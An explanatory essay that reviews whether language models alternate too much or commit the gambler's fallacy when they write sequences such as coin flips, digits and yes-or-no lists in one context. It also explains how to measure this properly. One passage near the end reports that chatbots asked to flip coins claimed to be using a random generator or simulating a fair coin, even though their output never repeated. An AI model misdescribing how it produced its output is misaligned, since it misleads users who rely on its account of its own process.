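# Do language models show the gambler's fallacy and negative recency across items in one context?

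## Negative recency, the gambler's fallacy and how to measure them

A large language model writes text one word at a time. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, and picks one. People now use these models to produce many answers in one go, such as twenty simulated coin flips, grades for thirty essays or a hundred invented survey respondents. The text so far includes the earlier answers, so each new answer can depend on them.

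People asked to invent a series of coin flips tend to switch between heads and tails too often. This is an example of negative recency, the tendency to avoid repeating recent items. After several heads in a row, many people also expect tails, which is the gambler's fallacy. If language models behave the same way within one context, researchers can't treat thirty grades as independent judgments or a hundred invented respondents as a random sample. Earlier items may instead make a model more likely to repeat itself, or affect later items in no consistent direction, so researchers need measures that distinguish these cases.

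### How a model writes one answer after another

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text available to the model when it writes the next token, including its own earlier answers. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token and adds it to the context, and then the process repeats. Before converting the scores, the procedure divides them by a number called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out.

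If c is the prompt and x₁, x₂, x₃ are three flips, the probability of the whole sequence is

P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × P(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂).

The flips are independent only if the second factor does not depend on x₁ and the third does not depend on x₁ or x₂. The procedure does not guarantee this. In ordinary text, earlier words carry information about later ones, and training rewards a model for using that information.

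Random sampling doesn't remove the dependence either. Suppose a model gives tails a probability of 0.6 after heads, and heads a probability of 0.6 after tails. Sampled at temperature 1, the sequence switches 60% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers this to about 57%. At temperature zero, where decoding always takes the likelier token, the output alternates indefinitely (HTHTHT...). In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, an experiment on coin flips written by language models, Van Koevering and Kleinberg set two conditions for unbiased randomness. The model has to put the right probability on each outcome, and the decoding has to preserve those probabilities.

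Separate calls, which each start from a fresh context, prevent one answer from influencing another, but they don't remove bias. A model could still answer "heads" in nine of ten calls.

### A pattern in behaviour and a belief about chance

A sequence shows negative recency when an outcome is less likely just after it has occurred than its overall rate suggests. The gambler's fallacy is the false belief that an independent random outcome becomes less likely because it has just occurred.

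A person can show negative recency without holding the gambler's fallacy, or hold the fallacy without showing negative recency. Suppose Anna and Ben are each told to fill a sheet with a hundred coin flips. Anna makes hers up and switches sides about 60% of the time, which is negative recency. But she doesn't hold the fallacy, because when asked for the chance of heads on a real coin that has just landed heads three times, she says one half. Ben flips a real coin and copies down the results, so his sheet is as random as the coin, but he commits the fallacy by insisting that a tail is due after three heads. A language model's invented flips and the probability it states when asked are also separate outputs, so testing one can't replace testing the other.

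The definition includes the word "false" because expecting a change of colour is sometimes correct. Drawing a red card from a shuffled deck of 52, half of them red, leaves 25 reds among 51 cards, so the chance that the next card is red falls to about 49%. On a roulette wheel, the same expectation is a common error. *Small samples and evolution* (Navarrete, Santamaría and Froimovitch, 2015) cites casino data in which only about 15% of players facing a streak of six or more ignored recent outcomes when choosing their next move. The rest included players who made the opposite error, the hot hand fallacy, and expected the streak to continue.

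Betting behaviour is also an imperfect guide to belief. In *Losses and External Outcomes Interact to Produce the Gambler's Fallacy*, Mossbridge, Roney and Suzuki (2017) asked people to make a series of guesses between two outcomes. They found that a run of the same outcome produced fallacy-like guessing when it coincided with a run of failed guesses, but not by itself. Some fallacy-like guessing may therefore be a reaction to losing rather than a belief about chance.

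### Alternation rate, autocorrelation and runs

A sequence of n flips has n − 1 neighbouring pairs. The alternation rate, a, is the share of those pairs that differ. Each pair from a fair coin differs with probability one half, so eight flips contain 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 alternations on average. People who make up flips alternate about 60% of the time, which gives an average of about 4.2 alternations in eight flips.

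Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each element of a sequence and the one before it. If heads is +1, tails is −1 and the two are equally common, the correlation is the average product of adjacent elements. Matching pairs have a product of +1 and differing pairs −1, so the correlation is (1 − a) − a, or 1 − 2a, where a is the proportion of adjacent pairs that differ. The human figure of 60% gives −0.2, strict alternation gives −1, and a fair coin gives 0.

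That formula fails when one outcome is more common than the other, and many models favour heads. If p is the share of heads and a is the observed alternation rate, independent flips alternate at a rate of 2p(1 − p), and the autocorrelation in a long sequence is 1 − a/(2p(1 − p)). Independent flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time therefore alternate in only 32% of pairs. If a model writes 80% heads and alternates in 40% of pairs, its rate is below 0.5, which looks like a tendency to repeat outcomes, but the autocorrelation is −0.25. Heads follow heads 75% of the time, less often than their overall 80%.

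Both measures compare only neighbouring outcomes, while run lengths also show longer patterns. A run is an unbroken stretch of the same outcome. For a fair coin, half of all runs have length one, a quarter have length two, and so on, so the mean is two. A source that alternates 60% of the time, regardless of earlier outcomes, has a mean run length of 1.67. The two sources differ most in long runs. Over a hundred flips, a fair coin has a 31.5% chance of producing a run of eight or more, and CHANCE's *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler's Fallacy* uses this figure to show how ordinary such runs are. For the alternating source, the chance is about 9%.

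When people invent sequences of flips, their choices depend on more than the last flip. In data from Rapoport and Budescu, which Dorst (2024) reproduces in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, people continued a streak 41.5% of the time overall, but the rate fell from 46% after a single outcome to 38% after two in a row and 29.8% after three. If only the last flip mattered, these three rates would be equal. An alternation rate reported alone would not show this decline.

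### Why a fair coin can look negatively recent

An obvious way to test for recency is to calculate what share of the flips that follow a head in a sequence are also heads. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that for a fair coin the expected share is below one half, which can be seen with as few as three flips.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them | Alternation rate |
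|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined | 0 |
| TTH | none | undefined | 1/2 |
| THT | T | 0 | 1 |
| HTT | T | 0 | 1/2 |
| THH | H | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | T | 0 | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 | 0 |

All eight sequences are equally likely. The share is defined for six of them, and its average over those six is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12. Yet four of the eight flips in the second column are heads, as expected from a fair coin. The average is below 1/2 because it gives each sequence the same weight, even though sequences in which heads cluster contain more of the relevant flips. HHH, which supplies two heads, counts only as much as HTT, which supplies a single tail.

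The bias shrinks as sequences lengthen and grows with the length of the streak. In a hundred flips of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is 0.35. An experimenter who asked a model for a hundred flips many times, computed that share within each reply and averaged the results would report a strong aversion to streaks even if the model's flips were fair and independent.

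Pooling the flips from all replies before calculating the share reduces the bias, which vanishes with enough replies. Another safeguard is to run simulated fair flips through the same analysis and compare the results. Miller and Sanjurjo note a related bias in sample autocorrelation, which averages −1/n for independent flips when the mean is estimated from the sequence itself, as is usual. With twenty flips that is −0.05, a quarter of the human effect. The alternation rate doesn't have this bias because its denominator is always n − 1, and it averages exactly one half in the last column of the table.

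The error biased a 1985 psychology study in which Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded from basketball shooting records that players do not get "hot", and that fans who think they do are under an illusion. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, the same data showed significant streak shooting. How much the shooting experiments can establish is still disputed. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019), a reanalysis of that evidence, quotes the view that the correction reopens, but does not answer, the question of whether people overestimate the hot hand.

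### How people write and predict random sequences

People alternate too often when they invent random sequences, and this is among the more robust findings about human judgment. Van Koevering and Kleinberg review the literature and report that the bias persists across changes in instructions, education and stress. It also appears when people judge sequences they did not write. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) collected new human ratings and found that people judged sequences with more alternation than chance to be more random, with a score of 0.66 where 0.5 would mean no preference. The model that best fitted the ratings gave each person an ideal alternation rate, lowered the ratings of sequences with unequal numbers of heads and tails, and adjusted for the longest streak.

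The standard explanation goes back to a 1971 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, who proposed that people believe in a "law of small numbers". Under the law of large numbers, the share of heads in a long sequence of coin flips settles near one half. People expect the same balance in a handful of flips. After HTHHH, a tail seems likelier to them because it would bring the sequence nearer to even.

The economist Matthew Rabin later modeled this with an observer who imagines each outcome as a ball drawn from a small urn and not put back. If the urn starts with five balls marked heads and five marked tails, then after three heads it holds two heads and five tails, and the chance of another head appears to be 2/7, or 29%. The model also explains belief in hot streaks. An observer unsure of the starting proportions will take a long run of heads as a sign that the urn started with mostly heads.

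Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, tested when people expect a streak to continue and when they expect it to reverse. Across six experiments, participants watched a random device, a goal-directed person or a financial market produce sequences of eight outcomes, some ending in streaks of two to seven. The experimenters varied what participants knew about the underlying rate. Participants mostly expected a streak to continue, and expected it more strongly as the streak grew. They leaned towards reversal only when the source was a random device with a fixed, known rate of one half. The gambler's fallacy is thus much narrower than a general tendency to expect change, and a prompt about a fair coin meets the conditions for it.

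The measured bias can also depend on whether people are asked for a probability or a prediction. In Rao and Hastie's data, as Dorst tabulates them, people put the probability of a continuation at 49.2% on average, but chose continuation only 40.0% of the time when they had to pick an outcome. Having to pick can exaggerate a slight bias, since a person who thinks tails is 51% likely and always picks the likelier side will pick tails every time. A model at temperature zero likewise always picks its most probable token.

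Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025) tested 750 American adults in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, published in *Psychological Science*. They ran five experiments with 150 participants each, and every participant saw 18 sequences of coloured balls. They argued that earlier work had mostly asked for point predictions (which colour comes next?) or had used sequences that were not truly independent. With independent sequences, they found a significant gambler's fallacy in point predictions but not in probability predictions. Sampling from the stated probabilities also failed to reproduce the point predictions. They concluded that the fallacy arises at the decision stage rather than in probabilistic reasoning.

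That result has not held up well. In *Replication Report*, van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main analyses, then used a simpler test on the same data. They found that people lean away from the most recent colour in both probability and point predictions, and more strongly as the streak grows. A second reanalysis, *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, also finds strong evidence of the fallacy in the probabilities. Van den Berg and colleagues still see a fundamental difference between the two kinds of prediction, while the second reanalysis fits both reasonably well with one model of probabilistic belief. Both use data from the original 750 people, so neither is a fresh replication. Still, the null result for probabilities seems to come from how the first team analysed them.

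### Whether a rational reasoner would do the same

Kevin Dorst, the philosopher on that team, had argued earlier that expecting a switch need not involve bad reasoning. Dorst imagines someone observing a process with two outcomes, such as which of two cars gets the best parking spot each morning. Each car wins half the time in the long run. The observer doesn't know whether successive mornings are independent, and considers three hypotheses. Under "Steady", every outcome has a 50% chance. Under "Switchy", a streak becomes more likely to end as it grows, as with cards drawn from a deck. Under "Sticky", it becomes more likely to continue. In the main simulations, the chance of a switch after a single outcome is 58% if the process is Switchy and 42% if it is Sticky. With each further repetition, the Switchy figure rises by eight points and the Sticky figure falls by eight, reaching 90% and 10%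 at a streak of five.

A Bayesian, someone who updates probabilities by how well each hypothesis predicted the data, forecasts by averaging over the three:

P(continue) = P(Switchy) × (0.5 − c) + P(Steady) × 0.5 + P(Sticky) × (0.5 + c),

where c is 0.08 after one outcome, 0.16 after two and 0.24 after three. With probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, three wins in a row give a 45% chance of a fourth. Any surplus of Switchy over Sticky tips the forecast towards a switch, even for someone who thinks Steady the likeliest of the three.

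Dorst argues that data from a fair process create that surplus. In a later summary, Dorst reports that after fifty outcomes from a Steady process, the simulated observers assign average probabilities of 83% to Steady, 14% to Switchy and 3% to Sticky, so they expect a switch with 51.4% probability. The surplus would eventually disappear if observers had perfect memory, but it persists when memory is limited. Observers who see a thousand tosses but remember only the number of heads in each block of fifty still give a streak of three a 45.8% chance of continuing.

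Dorst also had simulated observers write sequences. Those who remembered ten blocks continued streaks 40.6% of the time overall, and 43.7%, 37.4% and 32.5% of the time after streaks of one, two and three outcomes, close to the human figures. The match depends on the chosen number of draws the observers imagine before writing down the more common result. These figures use twenty draws. With one draw, the overall continuation rate is 46.5%, much closer to a fair coin's 50% than to the human rate.

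The whole argument rests on the premise that a fair process discredits Sticky faster than Switchy. Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed this premise in the comments on *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, Dorst's post about the paper. The premise fails for the simplest hypotheses. Suppose Switchy means a 60% chance of switching after every flip and Sticky means a 40% chance. Each switch then favours Switchy by 1.5 to 1, each continuation favours Sticky by the same ratio, and a fair coin produces switches and continuations equally often. Dorst agreed in reply that the effect needs a bias that builds up over a streak of at least two.

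One commenter went further and argued that the evidence balances even with the build-up. This is right on a logarithmic scale, because at any streak length a fair coin is as likely to switch as to continue, and the two results move the log-odds between Switchy and Sticky by equal and opposite amounts. But on Dorst's numbers the sequence HHHH favours Sticky by 7.6 to 1, while HTHT, the switchiest sequence of that length, favours Switchy by only 2.6 to 1. Long streaks are rare, so most observers see weak evidence for Switchy and a few see strong evidence for Sticky. The average of their probabilities favours Switchy. The premise therefore holds for the average and for most observers, provided they think in terms of streaks. Someone who instead expected a bias to build up over long stretches of alternation would not show the effect, and Dorst gives no decisive reason why people should consider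 only streak-based biases.

Experiments support the broader idea that limited experience shapes these habits. Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, showed all participants the same 200 random outcomes in chunks of 100, 10 or 5. The sequences people produced afterwards and their judgments of randomness varied with chunk length. Short windows distort what a person sees because, of the sixteen possible four-flip sequences, four contain HHT and only three contain HHH. The averaging error in the three-flip table could also mislead people. Miller and Sanjurjo, in *How Experience Confirms the Gambler's Fallacy when Sample Size is Neglected*, model a person who learns from many random sequences without accounting for how many flips each contributes. To that person, experience seems to confirm that streaks tend to break.

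Critics on LessWrong also objected to the name, because the gambler's fallacy concerns outcomes known to be independent, and a Bayesian who knew that would not expect a switch. Dorst replied that there is little evidence that people commit the fallacy under this narrow definition, and that under a broader one it is not a fallacy. The dispute is hard to settle with people because experimenters can't be sure what participants assume about a coin. With a language model, an experimenter can at least state in the prompt that the coin is fair and the flips are independent, so any probability the model gives other than one half is a mistake.

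## Random sequences that models write

Psychologists have long tested people for negative recency by asking them to make up a series of coin flips and studying the order of heads and tails. Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave the same task to six models from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They used the prompts "Flip 20 coins." and "Flip 20 fair coins." at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, with a separate call for each reply. To match earlier studies of people, they cut the replies into overlapping stretches of eight flips.

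### Twenty coin flips from six models

Even at the higher temperatures, most of the models averaged around five alternations in eight flips, compared with 3.5 expected for a fair coin and about 4.2 for people. Five alternations across seven adjacent pairs is a rate of 71%. If heads and tails are equally common, this gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of about −0.43, roughly twice the human figure. At temperature 0 the output was more rigid, with GPT-4 often alternating strictly and Llama 3 favouring the slightly less regular HTHHTHT.

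At low temperatures, nearly all the models wrote too few runs of every length from two up. At higher temperatures, GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote too many runs of two but still too few longer ones. Moderate alternation is enough to produce this second pattern. A source that switches 71% of the time, regardless of earlier outcomes, produces about 17% more runs of exactly two than a fair coin and a third fewer runs of three.

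Van Koevering and Kleinberg also report that models almost never write three heads in a row, which a high switching rate alone doesn't explain. The same source that switches on 71% of flips would still write HHH in 4% of triples, against 12.5% for a fair coin. If HHH is almost absent, the models must be especially unlikely to extend a streak of two heads, so their choices depend on more than the last flip. People also become less willing to continue a streak as it grows, but the decline is milder.

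The models' sequences were also too balanced. Most models averaged just over four heads in eight flips at high temperatures and clustered around that number more tightly than people do. Alternation produces balance by itself, so this isn't separate evidence of a bias. A fair coin gives exactly four heads in 27% of eight-flip stretches, while a source that switches 71% of the time but is otherwise unbiased does so in about 43%.

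The researchers correlated the eighth flip with each of the previous seven. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 showed a strong negative correlation with the seventh flip and weaker correlations with earlier ones. The researchers also fitted a regression that predicted the eighth flip from the previous seven, and measured its error as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is always 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. For flips invented by people, the lowest error in earlier work was slightly above 0.24, about what a constant 60% alternation rate would give (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). Most models had errors well below that at low temperatures, and their errors rarely approached 0.25 even at high ones. Llama 3's error was 0.149, and a source that alternated at a constant rate would need to switch 82% of the time to be that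 predictable.

### Two models that broke the pattern

GPT-3.5 wrote long runs of identical flips, including some of five or more, that rarely appeared in the other models' output. Its eighth flip correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the earlier ones. At high temperatures, its flips were about as hard to predict as those that people invent.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) independently found the same exception when it tested the same version of GPT-3.5 alongside GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 alternated more often than chance would produce and wrote short runs, and GPT-4 did so less strongly. GPT-3.5 showed no clear tendency to alternate. Its sequences varied more and contained too many tails when the prompt specified a coin that favoured tails. The paper calls the alternation pattern a gambler's fallacy, though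 these measurements cover only the sequences that the models wrote.

GPT-3.5 strongly favoured tails at low temperatures in Van Koevering and Kleinberg's data, which accounts for some of its long runs. If a coin lands tails 70% of the time, its runs of tails average 3.3 flips, against two for a fair coin, even though each flip is independent. But a skewed coin wouldn't produce the strong negative correlation seen in GPT-4, so GPT-3.5's weak correlation still makes it an exception.

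A larger problem is that the researchers discarded many replies. They rejected any reply with fewer than ten readable flips and asked again. Some models refused because they had no coin, some explained how to flip one, and some wrote gibberish. At temperature 1.0, the discarded share was 78% for GPT-3.5, 30% for Qwen 2.5, and between 8% and 17% for the other four. GPT-3.5's apparent randomness at that setting is therefore based on about a fifth of its replies. The figures for Gemma 2 conflict. The table lists no invalid replies at temperature 0, but according to the text, a hundred further requests at that setting all got the same refusal.

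Llama 3.1 was the other exception, with a prediction error of 0.248, almost that of a fair coin. Llama 3 had one of the lowest errors, although it uses the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). In follow-up tests, however, a smaller Llama 3.1 model alternated more often than a fair coin would. It alternated 64.7% of the time when the prompt asked only for letters separated by spaces, and 80% of the time when the prompt asked it to assign twenty patients at random to treatment or control. So the near-random result does not extend to the whole Llama 3.1 family or to other prompts.

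### What temperature changes

Raising the temperature weakens a model's preference for switching, but no finite temperature removes it. If a model switches 75% of the time at temperature 1, the odds of a switch are 3 to 1, and at temperature T they become 3^(1/T) to 1. Lowering the switch rate to the human rate of 60% would take a temperature of about 2.7.

Temperatures that high are unusable in practice. Flattening the probabilities makes the less likely side of the coin more likely, but it also raises the probability of every other token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Van Koevering and Kleinberg stopped at 1.5 because above it the models returned text with no identifiable flips. Even between 1.0 and 1.5, the share of invalid replies rose from 10% to 45% for GPT-4 and from 17% to 80% for Llama 3.1. The results at 1.5 therefore describe only the valid replies.

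Raising the sampling temperature within the usable range removed the strictest patterns. GPT-4 no longer alternated perfectly, the correlations between flips shrank, and most models became harder to predict. But most models still averaged about five alternations in eight flips.

The first flip changed even less. Over 94% of all the models' sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of sequences written by people. At temperature 1.5 with the "fair coins" prompt, Llama 3 still began every sequence with heads. GPT-4 did so 89% of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so 77% of the time, close to the human figure.

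Temperature also affects both variety between replies and variety within a reply, which are easy to confuse. At temperature 0 a model gives much the same reply every time, so a hundred replies may contain only one distinct sequence. A higher temperature makes the replies differ, but each can still alternate too much, so getting a hundred different sequences doesn't show that the flips within them are independent.

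### A skewed rate, a fixed opening and dependence

A model's sequences can be non-random in three ways. The model may favour one outcome overall, begin every reply the same way, or let its next choice depend on the last one. Only the third is negative or positive recency, and each can occur without the others. The invented sequences below have seventeen flips each, chosen so that the counts come out even.

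| Fault | Example | Share of heads | Heads after a head | Heads after a tail | Alternation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed rate | HHHTHHHHHTTHTHHHH | 13/17 | 9/12 | 3/4 | 0.375 |
| Dependence | HTHTTHTHHTHTTHHTH | 9/17 | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| Fixed opening | HTHHHTTHHTTTTHTHH | 9/17 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 0.5 |

In the skewed sequence, heads come up three quarters of the time after either a head or a tail, so the previous flip makes no difference, despite the low alternation rate.

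In the dependent sequence, heads comes up only a quarter of the time after a head and three quarters of the time after a tail. Heads and tails are still almost equally common overall, so counting them would not reveal this pattern.

The last sequence passes every check in the table. Its fault is visible only when you compare it with other replies, which repeatedly begin with HTHH.

Of 655 sequences that Van Koevering and Kleinberg collected from Llama 3, 638 (97.4%) began HTHH, compared with the 6.25% expected from a fair coin. The share was 100% at temperatures up to 0.6 and 82% at 1.5. This opening has only a small effect on the overall figures. If the other sixteen flips in a twenty-flip reply were fair, the reply would average 55% heads and 53% alternations. Llama 3's heavy alternation must therefore come mostly from later flips.

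The prediction error doesn't distinguish between these faults. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and its flips are independent, always predicting 0.8 gives a low error of 0.16, close to Llama 3's 0.149. A repeated opening also makes some flips easy to predict. The correlation between neighbouring flips is better evidence of recency because it accounts for a skewed rate, and an analyst can drop the first few flips to see how much of the correlation comes from the opening.

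When asked for a single coin flip, Llama 3 answered "heads" all 660 times, at temperatures from 0 to 1.0. This shows a strong preference for heads in a fresh context, but single flips can't show what the model would write after its own first answer.

### Digits, yes-or-no lists and decimals

When GPT-3.5 writes random digits, it avoids repeats much more than people do. *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (Harrison, 2024) compared 10,000 sequences from GPT-3.5 at its default settings with sequences from an earlier study of 37 people. Two neighbouring digits should match 10% of the time by chance, but they matched 7.6% of the time in the people's sequences and 0.1% of the time in the model's.

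The digits were almost equally common, at between 9.9% and 10.3% each, so a frequency count would not have revealed the dependence between them.

GPT-3.5 avoided repeats more than people did in this test, but it did not share their habit of counting up or down. Neighbouring numbers such as 4 and 5 made up 32% of people's pairs and 14% of the model's, compared with 18% expected by chance. Harrison presents the results as the model avoiding repetitive and sequential patterns more effectively than people. The model was closer to chance than people were on counting patterns, but it was much further from chance on repeats, which a random sequence should sometimes contain.

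The model in this test was a later version of GPT-3.5 than the one that wrote long runs of coin flips, and it also alternated when it wrote yes-or-no lists. In *Evaluating Binary Decision Biases in Large Language Models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) asked it, a version of GPT-4, and GPT-4o mini for lists of 100 answers. They used two prompts, "yes or no" and "Answer randomly, yes or no", and collected ten lists from each model for each prompt.

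"Yes" made up 49.8% to 53.4% of each set of 1,000 answers. But after a "yes", the chance of another was 35% to 36% when the prompt included the word "randomly", and 6% to 27% when it did not. These figures imply autocorrelations of roughly −0.3 to −0.36 with the word and −0.5 to −0.9 without it. Asking for randomness weakened the alternation, but it was still stronger than in the coin flips that people make up.

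The same data show that a small test can easily miss the effect. When Vidler and Walsh tested the sixty lists one at a time, 35 had no statistically significant dependence. A list of 100 answers contains only about fifty that follow a "yes", too few to detect a moderate bias reliably. When the ten lists for each combination of model and prompt were combined, the dependence was significant for every combination.

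Some lists are repetitive. In *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023) asked for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 from several sizes of the original LLaMA, a family of base models (trained only to predict text), and from Alpaca, a version further trained to follow instructions. They limited each list to ten numbers because the smaller models started repeating themselves in longer lists, even with a repetition penalty, a decoding rule that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text.

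The finding is informal, since the experiment measured how evenly the numbers were spread, not how each number depended on the one before it. Still, it points in the opposite direction from the coin flips. These were older and mostly smaller models without GPT-4's extensive later training, so whether a model avoids or repeats its earlier answers may depend on its training as well as on the task.

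Models also choose some numbers, such as 7 and 42, more often than others. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) links this skew to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The skew can appear even when a model writes only one number, so it doesn't show that the model avoids or repeats what it has just written.

### Tests of newer models

Most of the evidence on alternation comes from models that are now two or three years old. Tests published in 2026 cover newer models, but few examine order as directly.

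Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study, *FLIPS*, to identify models by the flaws in their random sequences. They took 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and varied the temperature, system prompt and other settings to produce 237 configurations. Each configuration wrote sequences made up of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or the words "car" and "sun".

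A model passed the test at a given step if neither of the two symbols was more than twice as likely as the other. Someone who alternates at the human rate of 60% would pass at every step, because 60 to 40 is only 1.5 to 1. For most symbol pairs, the models passed at fewer than a quarter of the steps. The preceding text usually determined the next symbol, so random sampling made little difference. This result doesn't establish negative recency, because a strong preference can favour a repeat as well as a switch.

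Sequences of 0s and 1s had an average pass rate of 74% on a standard set of randomness tests, compared with 46% for sequences of other pairs. Richardeau and colleagues suggest that models have seen many more binary strings than strings of arbitrary word pairs. A researcher who tests only 0s and 1s may therefore get an unusually favourable result.

A classifier identified the right configuration 77% of the time from the patterns in 32 replies. Measures of dependence on earlier symbols contributed 28% of the classifier's information, measures of the opening symbols contributed 14%, and the standard randomness tests contributed most of the rest. Because the patterns vary so much between configurations, an alternation rate measured in one model at one temperature is a poor guide to the rate in another configuration.

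Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each of fifteen probability distributions, they asked each model for 1,000 values in one reply, then checked whether the values had the right overall spread. The best model passed for 40% of the distributions and the median model for 7%. Even for a coin that should give a 1 on 70% of flips, only three models passed, and the worst model missed the target rate by 16 percentage points.

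The result of this test doesn't depend on the order of the values. A list of 700 ones followed by 300 zeros would pass, as would a list in which the model kept correcting to stay near 70% ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the models' limited success to this kind of correction within the context. If they are right, the values depend on earlier ones, and this dependence helps keep the overall rate on target. But they did not measure the dependence directly.

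*Prompting Luck*, a master's thesis by Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026), provides direct evidence about order in a newer reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b, released in August 2025, in place of the random number generator in a simple slot machine. Each spin was three numbers from 1 to 10, and the model wrote up to fifty spins in one reply. The researchers labelled each number as above or below 5.5 and counted the runs. The rates in the table come from those counts, and the z-score gives the distance from chance in standard deviations.

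| Source of the numbers | Runs | Switches between high and low | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random number generator | 3,039 | 51% | 1.0 |
| Model, bare instruction | 3,556 | 60% | 15.0 |
| Model, told to act as a slot machine | 2,803 | 48% | −2.7 |
| Same role, with betting credits explained | 1,532 | 28% | −31.5 |

With a bare instruction, the model alternated between high and low at about the rate at which people alternate heads and tails. Under the slot-machine prompts, seven of the eight versions produced significant clustering, the reverse of alternation, and the eighth was consistent with chance.

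Three identical numbers counted as a win, which should happen by chance in about 20 of 2,000 spins. The bare instruction produced 11 wins. The slot-machine prompts produced between 397 and 1,029, and one reply contained ninety numbers in a row that climbed through sequences such as 1 1 1, 2 2 2, 3 3 3. The same model can therefore show negative or positive recency depending on the scene the prompt describes. The ten numbers were nearly equally common in all these conditions, so checking their frequencies would not reveal either pattern.

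This result comes from one small model, and none of these studies measures how often the leading models of late 2026 alternate when they write flips directly. Those models may not behave like GPT-4, and greater ability may not have removed the bias. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were in the test where most models failed to match even simple distributions, and gpt-oss:20b still wrote dependent numbers when it reasoned before answering.

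Reasoning can help if the model uses it to carry out a suitable procedure. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong frontier models can produce fairly good random numbers by working step by step through a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a sequence that looks random. This takes a lot of computation, and the model must keep track of the generator's state between draws. With Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*, a model first writes an arbitrary string and then works out its answer from it. The method reduced bias in many models, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came close to real random sampling.

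A model that can run code can produce random flips more easily by calling a random number generator and copying the output. The flips are then as independent as the generator makes them, provided the model actually runs the code and copies the result accurately. In the slot-machine experiment, gpt-oss:20b once returned a Python script instead of the numbers.

A model's account of how it produced a sequence is not reliable evidence. *japancolorado's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes asking several chatbots to flip a coin and then typing "again". They answered heads and then tails, never two heads in a row, and many claimed to be simulating a fair coin or using a random number generator. To know whether a generator produced the flips, a user has to check the record of the code that the system ran.

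## What models predict after a streak

Suppose a language model is given a list of eight coin flips, all heads, and must estimate the chance that the ninth will also be heads. If the prompt specifies a fair coin and independent flips, the right answer is one half, and a lower answer is the gambler's fallacy. If the answer is above one half, the model may have inferred that the coin favours heads, or it may be continuing a pattern in the text, as it would with a list whose entries are all the same.

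If the prompt doesn't state that the coin is fair, it is sensible to infer a bias from a streak. Someone who starts out treating every rate of heads from 0% to 100% as equally likely should, after eight heads in a row, put the chance of another at 90%. The chance is still high for someone who starts out almost sure that the coin is fair. If one coin in a hundred has two heads and the rest are fair, eight heads in a row raise the chance that this is the two-headed coin from 1% to 72%, because a fair coin produces such a streak only once in 256 tries. The chance of another head is then 86%. On such a prompt, a model that answers 50% may be reasoning worse than one that answers 86%.

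### Telling the answers apart

Inferring a bias and continuing a pattern both raise the chance of heads after a streak of heads, so telling them apart requires other sequences. The table gives the chance of heads on the ninth flip under each explanation. The column for an unknown bias again assumes every rate of heads is equally likely at the start, which gives (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips.

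| Eight flips shown | Coin known to be fair | Gambler's fallacy | Unknown bias | Continued pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHHHHHHH | 50% | below 50% | 90% | near 100% |
| TTTTHHHH | 50% | below 50% | 50% | unclear |
| HTTHTTHT | 50% | above 50% | 40% | near 0% |
| HTHTHTHT | 50% | above 50% | 50% | near 100% |

HTTHTTHT is the most useful of these. It ends in a tail, so the gambler's fallacy favours heads, but continuing the repeated HTT would give a second tail. HTHTHTHT is much less useful, because the fallacy and the pattern both favour heads. Once a model has written a few alternating flips, it can keep alternating just by continuing the pattern in its own text.

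A model may also prefer one word regardless of the earlier flips. Llama 3, for example, answered "heads" every time Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked it for a single flip. An experimenter can allow for this by testing the model after a streak of heads and after an equally long streak of tails. Suppose a model gives heads a 70% chance after eight heads and a 90% chance after eight tails. It strongly prefers "heads", but it also shows negative recency, because it gives heads a lower chance after heads than after tails. The 70% figure alone would suggest that the model expects the streak to continue.

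A single guess can't show whether a model is biased toward one side after a streak, because "heads" and "tails" are equally good guesses for a fair coin. Detecting a bias requires the model's token probabilities or its guesses over many separate calls.

### Direct questions about the next flip

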